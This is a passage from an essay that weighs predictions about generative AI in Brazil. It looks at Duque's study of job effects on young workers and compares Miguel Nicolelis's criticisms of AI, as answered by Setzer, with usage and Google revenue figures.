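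Both could be right, since an image generator can help an outsider enter the trade and still reduce the total paid work for illustrators. We can't tell from one hired driver which effect is larger.

There is better evidence on Brazilian jobs as a whole. Duque's *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil*, published by the economics institute of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, puts the number of workers affected by generative AI at 30 million, though being affected does not mean being dismissed. The effects are concentrated among people aged 18 to 29, whose employment and income have fallen, and Duque's analysis suggests that AI is replacing tasks in entry-level jobs. Duque presents the evidence as preliminary, but this risk is more specific than the "economic and social risks" in the description, and it falls on much the same age group that made up most of Iamarino's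 audience in 2016.

### Nicolelis and the record number of users

The last expectation was about speed. Iamarino's list includes a February 2023 Reuters report, based on an analyst's note, that ChatGPT had set a record for the fastest-growing user base. The fact that millions of people tried a free website out of curiosity doesn't show that it will change their lives. Nicolelis has criticized AI since 2023, though his main argument has changed.

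Miguel Nicolelis's criticism is useful to compare with the video because he is also a Brazilian scientist with a large audience, and he has worked with neural networks for decades. He is best known for connecting brains to machines, including the exoskeleton that a paralysed man used to kick a ball at the opening of the 2014 World Cup in São Paulo. In July 2023 he told the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* that AI was marketing for exploiting human labour. Setzer (2023) reproduced the interview with his own replies in *Comentários a uma entrevista de Miguel Nicolelis*.

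Nicolelis's 2023 argument was mainly about the word "intelligence". He held that intelligence emerges when organisms interact with their environment and each other, and that it is a product of natural selection, which binary code can't reproduce. He concluded that algorithms are, "by definition", not intelligent. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had been impressed by how fast language models write and how many languages they use. Nicolelis answered that a tortoise is extremely intelligent, only slow, and said he would like to see ChatGPT survive a Palmeiras football match.

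Setzer, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, agreed that "artificial intelligence" was the wrong name and that "machine learning" was no better. But he pointed out that programs were already taking over functions that used to require people, and that ten years earlier no computer scientist would have thought text of ChatGPT's quality possible. Looking at what programs can do is more useful than Nicolelis's definition of intelligence. If only evolved organisms can be intelligent, nothing a program does could count as evidence against him, and an illustrator can't use his definition to judge whether she will have work next year.

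By August 2026 his argument was more economic and easier to check. He told Terra that ordinary people would notice no difference if AI disappeared. He said AI companies make no profit and have not found a market, so they frighten people about the technology's power to raise their valuations. He cited American research in which most companies that adopted AI saw no financial gain, and said AI costs more than the employees it replaced. He also worried about the effects of heavy use on memory, attention and creativity, and about how much water and electricity AI consumes. He does not consider himself anti-technology, and he rejects the idea that any of this is inevitable.

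The search figures are evidence against the claim that AI makes no difference. AI Mode alone had 75 million daily users in 2025, and people who never signed up for a chatbot now get machine-written answers when they use Google. Those numbers are worldwide, so use in Brazil may differ. They also don't show that anyone is better off, and Nicolelis could fairly reply that people would easily go back to a list of links. But the description was right in its narrower suggestion that chatbots might change how people use the internet.

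The financial evidence is mixed. Pichai reported that Google's revenue from cloud computing grew by 82% in the second quarter of 2026 and credited demand for AI infrastructure and AI products, so at least one company has found a market. But PPC Land reported that Alphabet's net income that quarter, $112.1 billion, depended heavily on nearly $98 billion in other income, most of it unrealised gains on shares it holds. Google is an investor in Anthropic, so some of that gain probably reflects the rising valuations of AI companies that Nicolelis complains about. Google's strong sales also don't show that its customers are getting their money's worth, which was the point of the research he cited.

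His position is weakest on work. Illustrators and journalists are ordinary people, and if their trades are disappearing, AI has made a great difference to them. He may mean that AI doesn't benefit ordinary people, which would be consistent. Duque's findings on young workers fit equally well with his 2023 warning that ChatGPT would widen the inequality between employers and employees and with the video's promise of economic risks. They don't show why employers are cutting back. AI may now do the tasks that beginners used to do, or, as Nicolelis believes, marketing may have persuaded employers to buy an expensive substitute. If Nicolelis is right, companies should start hiring beginners again once they add up the costs.
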